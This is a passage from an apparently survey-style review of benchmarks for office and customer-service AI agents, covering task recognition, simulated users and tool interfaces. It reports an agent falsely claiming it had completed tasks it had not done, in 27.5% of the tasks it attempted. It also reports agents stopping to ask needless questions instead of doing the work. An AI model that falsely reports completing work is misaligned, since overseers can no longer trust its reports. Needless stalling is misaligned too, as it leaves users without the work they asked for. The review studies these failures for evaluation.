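| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

Three of the four weakest models lost much of their lost credit by failing to find tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about 60 of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of its lost credit. It also took on about 71 requests per run that were addressed to colleagues. Missed tasks accounted for 44% of the lost credit for GPT-5.4 mini and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-6 Luna, the remaining model, found more of the tasks, and 57% of its lost credit came from stopping to ask questions.

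The five best models missed only three to nine tasks per run and lost most of their points in the second stage. They had particular trouble in business systems, where the agent must change every record that a rule selects and no others. They scored 0.45 to 0.56 per task there, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 on documents and messages.

A small error in the first stage can also ruin the second. In one task, a colleague asks in chat which jobs in an experiment failed and why, and adds that nothing has arrived by email yet. Claude Opus 5.5 found the two failed jobs and emailed the reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same jobs and reasons, but it answered in chat and scored zero. It had left the email request out of the task description it wrote for itself. Zero seems harsh for a correct answer that reached the right person, although an employee who kept ignoring such requests would annoy people.

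This kind of test can expose false reports even when nobody replies to the agent. In 27.5% of the tasks it attempted, GPT-5.4 mini said it had finished the work but had made no relevant change. In one case, it found an old message from its user saying that a document had already been sent. The message was about an earlier request, but the agent took it as proof that the new one was done.

The end-to-end score does not count false alarms, because the second stage covers only the real tasks and the agent never acts on the others. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated about 68 already answered requests per run as still open. In a real office, it might have sent dozens of people something they already had. A firm choosing an agent would need to look at precision as well.

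Chen and colleagues conclude that recognising work and completing it are distinct abilities. Across the 17 models, precision correlated only weakly with execution (0.27). Recall correlated more strongly (0.65), so models that find more of the work also tend to do it better.

### Agents that stop to ask

Nobody replies to agents in AutoBuddy-Bench, so stopping to ask a question or report being blocked counts as a failure, though it can earn a little partial credit on document tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task but ranked seventh, and it stopped in this way in 41% of the tasks it attempted. GPT-6 Luna did so in 55% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 7%.

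Whether it is fair to penalize an agent for asking a question depends on the question. In one case, an employee received two requests from the same person on the same day. The first, by email, was to send every unsent invoice with a balance of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. The other, by chat, was to send every overdue unsent invoice. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied, and sent nothing. It scored zero on both tasks.

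The agent could have satisfied both requests by sending every invoice that met either rule. But its question was understandable, because invoices are hard to take back. A real colleague could have replied "both", and the agent would have lost a few minutes.

Other questions were clearly unnecessary. On three tasks about a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material in every run, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all nine of its attempts with the material provided. Chen and colleagues don't report how many questions were of each kind. If they added a simulated colleague who answered, they could measure how often a reply was enough for the agent to finish, and GPT-6.1 Sol might rank much higher.

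Tuning an agent to do well on this benchmark would teach it never to ask questions. That habit would hurt it on SWE-CoWork, where an agent that asks nothing learns almost none of the requirements.

### An expert's selection or the whole company

Even an agent with a clear request may struggle to find the documents it needs. Benchmark designers often remove this difficulty by supplying a few relevant files. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) criticizes clean, independent files as unlike real workplaces, where information is scattered across folders and versions. Yining Hua and Levi Lian, who created *WorkWorlds*, measured how much difference preselecting the files makes.

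The benchmark simulates a pharmaceutical company, reconstructed from materials that a real one donated, and the simulation can be rebuilt identically for every run. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as an audit of a supplier's changes. For each task, each expert picked the files that an agent would need. They chose a median of nine files, while some of the simulated employees could see 775.

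Hua and Lian then gave agents the same tasks with either an expert's selection or everything the employee could see on that date. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task four times under each condition, for a total of 192 runs. A grader marked the results against 72 criteria.

| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
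| Necessary evidence found | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when the agent found the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The agents passed fewer criteria when they had the whole company to search, apparently because they often failed to find the right files. Once they had found the evidence, they did about equally well under both conditions (third row of the table), so the extra files don't seem to have confused them. Hua and Lian calculated that the agents would have passed about 78% of the criteria, enough to close the gap, if they had found the evidence as often as they did with an expert's selection.

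This explanation is plausible, but the calculation doesn't prove it. The criteria for which agents missed the evidence may have been harder, so agents would have failed them more often even with the right file open.

When experts selected the files, Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points and Claude Opus 5 gained only 6.2, so Claude Opus 5's lead shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Much of that lead seems to have come from being better at finding the relevant files, an advantage that a benchmark with preselected files would largely hide.

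Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task also changed the pass rate, by 6.6 points on average. On one task, defending a validation study, agents did worse with either expert's files than with the whole company, although they found the listed evidence equally often. The experts may have left out related records that the agents needed to understand that evidence.

The experiment covers only eight tasks at one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and Hua and Lian warn that the interval itself may be unreliable with so few tasks. The direction of the difference is better supported than its size, because the experts' selections raised the pass rate on seven of the eight tasks and for all three models. Where 775 files were available, the experts chose only about 1% of them, and a larger selection might have given a different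 result.

Nobody else in the company was active during a run. An employee who can't find a document usually asks someone where it is, but these agents could only keep searching. The agents might have recovered part of the loss if they had asked colleagues who could answer.

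## How closely simulated people match real ones

An agent's score depends partly on how well a language model plays the customer or colleague it talks to. A good simulation could have any of three qualities:

- *Script-following*: the simulated person pursues the goals in its instructions and knows only what they say it knows.
- *Realism*: it writes and reacts as people do.
- *Interchangeability*: if a person took its place, agents would get the same scores, or at least rank in the same order.

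A simulation can have one of these without the others. The model playing Yusuf Rossi, the keyboard customer in τ-bench, could state every preference in its instruction correctly, but in polite, complete sentences that few shoppers would type. Whether that changes the agent's score depends on how well the agent would handle shorter, vaguer messages.

### Mistakes in following the script

Xu et al. checked whether the simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany follow their scripts. In an early version of all 41 tasks that involve these colleagues, they found one attempt in which a colleague caused a problem. Its role description was ambiguous, and they have since fixed it. They conclude that such errors are rare and expect better models to make even fewer.

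The check is reassuring but small. If Xu and colleagues read one attempt per task, a single error would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as 13%. They may also have overlooked minor mistakes, such as the one Alex made about Chen Xinyi's job.

The check also doesn't show whether the simulated colleagues behave like real ones, or whether agents' scores would change if a different model played them. A simulated finance director could give the right answer every time, but sooner, more fully and more patiently than a real one would. Xu and colleagues report no comparison with real employees and no test with a different model playing the colleagues.

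Script errors may be more common among simulated customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations from τ-bench's retail tasks and blamed the simulated customer alone for 40% of the failures. They read only failed conversations, so the share among all conversations would be lower. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, had a language model judge the customer's messages in more than 700 airline conversations. About 28% of the standard simulated customer's messages missed the intent of the task.

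### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench with real people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read the task instructions, chatted with the agent and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 retail and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations in total. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so only the customer changed.

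They compared four kinds of behaviour: communication style, sharing information, clarifying, and reacting to errors. Each one combines several simple counts, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite word. The score for a single count is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H is the figure for people. Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. The table shows some of the underlying counts.

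| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give information sooner than real ones. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers or email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

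GPT-4o sounded unsure twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B used expressions of certainty, such as "definitely", in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

People pushed back more bluntly than simulated customers when something went wrong. In an airline task where the agent had opened the wrong booking, the participant answered "No" and then repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to a booking that didn't match the trip it had described. These examples are clearer evidence than Zhou and colleagues' phrase counts, which cover all messages and so can't show how customers respond to errors in particular.

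An overall index averages the four behaviour scores with a score for survey ratings and one for the agent's success. DeepSeek V3.1 came first with 76.0 out of 100, well below the 92.7 from comparing groups of human participants with one another. Newer models weren't reliably closer to real people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Xu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer script errors, but those models may not be more realistic.

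### Effects on the agent's score

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the customer volunteers information, tolerates mistakes and never gets really annoyed.

Some of the 14-point gap may exist because the participants were playing a part. A real shopper knows which keyboard they want, but a participant can overlook a line of the instruction, which makes the final records wrong. Seshadri and colleagues found signs of this in their own trial, where they blamed the human customer alone for 28 of the 45 failures they read. Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations that a judge model considered badly role-played, which should have reduced the problem. Still, 63.6% is an imperfect estimate of how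 the agent would do with real customers.

By contrast, the agent did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A lower score for the agent therefore doesn't mean that a simulated customer is more realistic.

A model that sounds little like a real customer can still give a fair idea of how often an agent will succeed. Both studies calculate a *calibration error* by grouping tasks by difficulty, taking the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers in each group, and averaging the gaps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, this error was 8.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of participants, even though the model scored only 61.9 on the overall index. DeepSeek V3.1, the most realistic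 model by that index, had a larger error of 11.9 points.

An agent's score can also depend on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks with each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap is far larger than the one between the top three agents on the banking leaderboard, so a fair comparison of agents requires the same simulated customer.

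### Ratings from customers

A company may also want to know whether customers liked the service. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants. The model rated the experience much higher than people did, scoring the agent 1.11 points higher for human-likeness on a three-option scale. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, but it gave slightly lower ratings than people for whether the agent had completed the task.

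The participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed. Some of the answer keys for these conversations were probably wrong, and some participants couldn't tell that the agent had changed the wrong record. They considered the agent unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that the grader passed. Correct refusals explain some of these cases, since a participant who is rightly denied a refund may still report that the task wasn't done.

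Training models to simulate users may bring their ratings closer to real people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares trained models with models that were only prompted, using 909 conversations between people and AI assistants. The trained models' ratings correlated better with the people's own ratings at every model size tested. The conversations were about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, so the finding would need to be tested separately for customer service.

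### Which people the simulation matches

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so they wouldn't influence how people wrote.

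The table compares the groups aged 18 to 34. The higher a group's calibration error, the less accurately results with the simulated customer, also played by GPT-4o, predicted results with that group.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
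| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect gap was much larger among older people. Among those aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded on 52.1% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. Race and dialect coincided in the American sample, so the study can't establish that dialect itself caused the difference.

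Across all ages, the agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rate with the simulated customer was 50.0%, which is close to the first group's result but more than 10 points above the second's. A company relying on the simulated result would not have known that the agent served some customers worse.

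Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard. On the three tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Some of that gap is probably due to how they chose the tasks, because they used the same five simulated attempts per task to select the tasks and to calculate the 0% success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the true success rate with simulated customers on these tasks may be above zero. The comparison between dialect groups doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same tasks.

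### Excessive agreement

Several studies describe simulated people as too cooperative. Nakash and colleagues call this "benevolence bias", and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompted models write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. In the trial by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns and real people in 19.9%, which is consistent with the GPT-4o figures from Zhou and colleagues.

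Simulated teams have a similar tendency. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations among teams of three to nine simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1. Three programs ran the conversations, including Sotopia, the platform TheAgentCompany uses for its simulated colleagues. The teams had to generate ideas, choose between options, negotiate or carry out a plan.

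A second model sorted each message into categories from research on small groups, such as giving a suggestion, agreeing or showing tension. Suggestions, information, opinions and agreement made up most messages under all three programs, while disagreement and tension were rare. Negotiation tasks, such as dividing limited funds between health, business and the arts, did not strongly increase disagreement. In the program where a single process wrote the whole conversation, larger teams reached consensus more often.

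Vijjini and colleagues had no human teams for comparison, and real coworkers also agree most of the time, so we can't tell from their results how much disagreement is missing. A stronger sign that some is missing is that a dispute over money produced little more friction than other tasks. If simulated coworkers behave this way in an office benchmark, an agent will rarely have to persuade anyone, and a high score will be poor evidence that it could.

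### Attempts to make simulated people more realistic

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

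Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Limiting the simulated customer's politeness reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants, so an instruction that works for one group needs testing on the others.

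Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed four kinds of difficult customer: those who ask for unavailable services, wander off the subject, lose patience, or send incomplete messages. An impatient customer becomes more likely to get angry with each delay or failure, and stays cynical afterwards. To keep the tasks solvable, a separate program tracks which facts the customer has given and makes sure the customer gives the rest before the conversation ends. With these customers, agents' success fell significantly on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

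This design separates realism from script-following, because the customer can be difficult without withholding anything the agent needs. It is a good stress test, with behaviours drawn from marketing research and real chat logs. But the score estimates success with only one kind of difficult customer, so a company would also need to know how often such customers get in touch.

Other designs limit what the simulated person knows and let it react to the agent's work. In *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user has a private goal, a *knowledge boundary* that excludes facts it couldn't reasonably know, and a memory of the conversation. It can also edit shared files. After reading the agent's first analysis, for example, it may replace the source table, so the agent has to notice the change and redo the affected work. This is closer to working with a colleague than anything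 in τ-bench. Zou and colleagues built these environments mainly to train agents, and better scores after training aren't evidence that the simulated user behaves like a person.

Nakash and colleagues try to make the simulated conversations more varied. Their program saves a conversation at a point where a different reply could matter, writes three alternative replies, and continues with the one least like the original. They tested this with six conversations per airline task. When four of the six were branches created this way, the conversations exposed at least one failure on 43 tasks, compared with 40 when all six were complete conversations. The gain is modest, but branching also costs slightly less because it reuses the opening of each conversation.

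### When simulation is enough

Simulated people are more practical than human participants for large or repeated tests. Measuring pass^4 for one agent on τ-bench's 165 tasks takes at least 660 conversations, more than Zhou and colleagues collected in their human trial. A developer can repeat a simulated test after every change to an agent, for as long as the model playing the customer remains available. Human participants also differ from one another, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

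Simulations may also preserve broad comparisons when the exact scores are wrong. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much agents gain from human participation. In one test on 60 tasks, only the model playing the human changed. Every combination of agent and simulated human showed a gain, though its size varied. This makes the result less likely to depend on one model's habits, but all the models could share a bias towards being helpful.

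There is less evidence on rankings. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested only one agent with people, so neither study shows whether people and simulated customers would rank several agents in the same order. An easy simulated customer could change the ranking by raising some agents' scores more than others. For example, an agent that is especially good at drawing information out of terse customers gains little from one who volunteers everything.

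A simulated user could also favour particular agents. A separate team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*), introduced ten faults into simulated users who worked with agents on software and documents. Telling the users to favour one agent changed the agents' scores and ranks. Three existing sets of quality measures all missed this fault, and their combined scores were higher for users who accepted broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults. It then compared six simulators on matching individual users, matching users as a group and ranking agents, and none was best at all three.

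Simulation is enough to find faults, check whether a change helped, and identify large differences between agents under the same conditions. Trials with people are needed to support claims about how often an agent will succeed with real customers, whether those customers will be satisfied, and whether the agent serves different groups equally well. They are also needed before relying on a ranking of agents with similar scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds.

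Almost none of this evidence concerns colleagues. Both comparisons with people used τ-bench customers, who want the agent's help and have nothing else to do during the conversation. A real colleague has other work and may have good reasons to refuse. SWE-CoWork's colleagues sometimes postpone their answers, but that doesn't show they do so as often as real engineers. The 41 TheAgentCompany tasks that involve colleagues would be a manageable place to start comparing simulated colleagues with people. Office workers could play the colleagues from the same profiles. Three attempts at each task would take 123 runs per agent, a quarter of the number of conversations in the τ-bench trial.

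## Interfaces and the use of several tools in one task

An agent can reach its colleagues, its customers and the company's records only through software. Benchmarks differ in how much software they provide and how the agent operates it. People use "multi-tool" to describe several of these differences.

### Four meanings of "multi-tool"

A benchmark may offer several *kinds of interface*, such as a browser, a terminal and function calls. It may contain many *applications*, which are separate programs such as mail and a calendar. It may offer many *functions*, which are single actions such as cancelling a meeting. Its tasks may also have high *dependence*, meaning that the agent needs information from one application to do the work in another.

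A benchmark can be high on one of these measures and low on the others. In one group of tasks in TheMCPCompany, the agent makes a single small change on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, such as adding a tag to a resource. It can search more than 18,000 functions, but it needs very few of them and works in only one application. WorkBench has 26 functions and one kind of interface, yet some of its tasks have high dependence, because whether the agent should book a meeting or send an email depends on the website statistics.

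A task can use two applications without the work in one depending on the work in the other. In a task from Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), the agent prepares for an audit by creating a folder of documents in Google Drive and marking two incidents as resolved in an IT system. Claude Opus 4.8 created the folder and looked up the incidents at the same time, since neither step required the other's result.

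Published totals often describe a whole benchmark without showing how many applications or interfaces a single task needs. According to *StarHarness* (2026), AutomationBench's finance tasks cover 47 simulated business applications, but one task may need only a few of them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench as 114 tasks that combine graphical programs, a command line, code and a browser. An agent could use all of these interfaces on one application.

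### One order placed in three ways

The table shows what passes between an agent and its software through the four main interfaces.

| Interface | What the agent receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A text outline of the page, a screenshot, or both | Clicks, typing and page addresses |
| Desktop | Screenshots of the whole screen | Mouse movements, clicks and key presses |
| Function calls | A list of functions, then the result of each call | A function's name and the details it needs |
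| Terminal | The printed output of each command | Commands and short programs |

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter with recordings of three agents trying to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue on ServiceNow.

One agent had functions supplied through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. It found the iPad in the catalogue but had no function for placing orders, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The browser agent reached the catalogue page but got lost in a frame, which is a page embedded inside another page. It took many expensive steps and never placed the order.

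The terminal agent sent requests directly to ServiceNow's *application programming interface* (API), the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. Its first attempts failed because it misplaced quotation marks and guessed the wrong addresses. It then saved the request in a file, tried other addresses and completed the order for about a tenth of the browser agent's cost. The two agents that failed both seem to have understood what the user wanted.

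On a desktop, the agent can use any installed program, but it has to turn each decision into a position on the screen. In OSWorld, as described in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the computer is a virtual machine that starts from a saved state, with particular files and windows open. The agent gets screenshots, sometimes with a text outline of what is on the screen, and a script inspects the machine at the end. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* cites AppAgent, a phone-operating agent, as a system that can pick the right button and still narrowly miss it.

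### Browser tasks in WorkArena

WorkArena has 33 types of task, such as filling in an incident form, filtering a list, ordering from a catalogue or reading a chart. WorkArena++ combines such operations into longer workflows. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) puts the average WorkArena task at 10 steps and WorkArena++ tasks at 30 to 50. The longer tasks require more planning and memory, but the agent still works in one interface on one platform. Bechard and colleagues report that WorkArena++ showed planning, reasoning and finding information to be the main obstacles for browser agents.

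For a recent test of the shorter tasks, Bechard and colleagues adapted WorkArena to make 330 tasks, ten versions of each type, and rewrote the graders to check the platform's records. Browser agents' completion rates ranged from 62.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. On average across four models, the agents completed 91% of catalogue orders but only 36% of tasks involving dashboard charts. Because the graders are new, these figures can't be compared directly with WorkArena scores from 2024.

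### Desktop tasks in OSWorld

The original *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks. Computer science students who were new to the tasks and the software completed about 72% of them. Models have since passed that figure on OSWorld-Verified, a later revision. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), last updated in August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% when working from the screen alone, without text outlines or code. The best complete agent reached 90.2%. Controlling a desktop for a few minutes is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, although the students' 72% is weak evidence of how well experienced office workers would do.

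These tasks typically take a person about two minutes and involve 1.35 applications on average. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve an average of 2.44 applications or web services. Many of these longer tasks also have high dependence. To submit one expense claim, the agent reads a guide, finds receipts in Gmail, matches them to bank charges, and recovers the employee's details from an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the simulated user.

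At release, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab attributes the failures mostly to agents forgetting instructions, missing messages, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking results. Clicking rarely caused a failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

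Scores have risen quickly since June. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% with partial credit. That run used modified tasks and grading, which may explain some of the rise from 20.6%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, also with partial credit, at about 40 minutes per task.

A desktop benchmark may not measure skill with graphical programs, because agents can also work through code, APIs and files. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on these other methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between them and the graphical programs. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its score from 13.9% to 18.2%, or by about five tasks. The difference is small, but it came from how the harness passed on actions, with the model and tasks unchanged.

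### Moving between office applications

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents perform as tasks require more applications. Of its 300 tasks, 93 need one application, 95 need two and 112 need three. The nine applications include Word, Excel, a calendar and email, and together they have only 23 functions. The agent sees the functions of one application at a time and must call a separate function to switch.

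In a two-application task, the agent reads the names of a training session's participants in a spreadsheet and creates a calendar event for each one. In the three-application version, it also emails them the details. In both versions, the later steps depend heavily on the first, because if the agent misses a name in the spreadsheet, everything that follows is incomplete.

| | One application | Two applications | Three applications |
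|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 60.0% | 21.4% |
| Two graduate students | 96% | 96% | 88% |

These results are for 2024 models and are mainly useful for their pattern. GPT-4o lost only 4.5 points when tasks went from one application to two, then almost 39 when they went from two to three. The small first drop suggests that switching applications is not the main difficulty, since two-application tasks already require it. Wang and colleagues made the three-application tasks by extending two-application ones, so they are longer and have more points where the model can fail.

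Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. The models saw all 23 functions listed at once, so they did not need to switch between applications. On tasks with more than one application, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.1% to 35.8%, while the score of Llama 3, an open model, rose from 21.7% to 24.2%. Neither model improved nearly enough to explain the earlier drop.

Agents failed some tasks because they didn't combine the applications correctly. To edit a PDF, for example, an agent had to convert it to a Word document, change that, and convert it back. Instead, agents repeatedly tried to edit the PDF directly with a function that didn't exist.

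### Eighteen thousand functions in TheMCPCompany

OfficeBench's 23 functions fit easily into a model's instructions. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when there are too many to fit. It keeps TheAgentCompany's tasks and simulated colleagues but replaces the browser with functions: 1,085 for GitLab, 520 for RocketChat, 52 for Plane and 11 for ownCloud. It also adds Azure, whose 16,837 functions bring the total to 18,505.

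The agent starts with one function that searches for other functions and another that calls them. To search, it writes a short query. An *embedding model* converts the query and each function's description into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the meanings are similar. The search returns the functions whose descriptions are closest to the query. In one attempt, the agent found a function for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for a function to look one up. Weaker models often missed such requirements until a call failed.

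Searching for functions step by step works much better than searching once with the task's own wording. A search using the task description returned only 16% of the necessary functions in the top 20 results. GPT-4.1, writing its own queries, found 45% while retrieving fewer than 14 functions on average. Task descriptions can leave out what the agent needs to search for. For example, an instruction to fix a broken app rarely mentions the permission settings that broke it.

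The table shows the share of the 175 adapted tasks that each model completed, with the average cost per task in brackets. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the agent a small set of functions that was enough for the task.

| Model | Browser | Searching for functions | Functions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% ($2.20) | 42.3% ($0.85) | 44.6% ($0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% ($5.02) | 39.4% ($2.75) | 47.4% ($2.13) |
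| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% ($14.58) | 39.4% ($7.29) | 48.0% ($7.17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% ($0.41) | 22.9% ($0.26) | 38.9% ($0.17) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% ($1.72) | 27.4% ($0.75) | 36.0% ($0.56) |
| o3 | 22.9% ($1.17) | 37.1% ($0.83) | 40.6% ($0.65) |

Five of the six models completed more tasks when they searched for functions than when they used the browser, and all six cost less to run that way. The browser agent has to read whole pages, whereas a function returns only what the agent asked for. The gain in completed tasks was large for o3 but only four tasks for GPT-5.

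The supplied functions raised completion by about 13 points on average over the browser, but part of that gain came from help with the task itself. A person had worked out which functions were sufficient, and a short list of them strongly hints at the method. The agent that searched for its functions gives a fairer comparison, although it also had advantages. It was compared with an agent using a text-only browser, and it could upload and download files through functions instead of ownCloud's awkward web pages, then edit them with Python. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also adapted the instructions and graders, so the comparison changes more than the interface, but the office work stays mostly the same.

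Agents did worse when they had to search for functions than when the functions were supplied, but difficulty finding them was not the main reason. The researchers looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 completed only when it had the right functions from the start. In half of these, when it had to search, it found the right functions but ignored part of the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the code repositories. In another third, it used a plausible substitute, such as posting in a channel and tagging someone instead of sending a direct message.

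In the Azure tests, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a named resource, but only one of seven complex tasks, such as repairing an application that depends on several services. The same functions were available for both kinds of task. On the complex tasks, the models tended to assume a common cause, usually permissions, and often didn't check whether the repair had worked. The tests covered only 17 tasks and used models from 2025, but the gap is too large to attribute to the number of functions.

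### Terminal, browser and supplied functions on the same tasks

In April 2026, Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow made a broader comparison using 729 tasks: the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 192 on GitLab, and 207 on ERPNext, an open-source system for accounts, stock and orders. In each comparison, the same model worked through a browser, a terminal, or a publicly available set of MCP functions.

| Model | MCP functions | Browser | Terminal |
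|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |

Using the terminal cost between two and eight times less than using the browser. Three of the four models succeeded almost equally often with either interface, while the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed clearly more tasks in the terminal.

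MCP functions did far worse here than in TheMCPCompany, mainly because the function sets had large gaps. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues had checked that every task was possible with their functions. Bechard and colleagues deliberately used existing sets without adding to them, and 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that the functions didn't include. For instance, the agent couldn't order from the catalogue, so it scored zero on all 90 ordering tasks.

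Even on the 444 tasks of types possible through all three interfaces, agents with MCP functions completed only 52% to 60%, compared with 73% to 79% for agents with the terminal. Some MCP functions accepted only a few of a record's fields, so agents could not fill in the others when a user asked them to.

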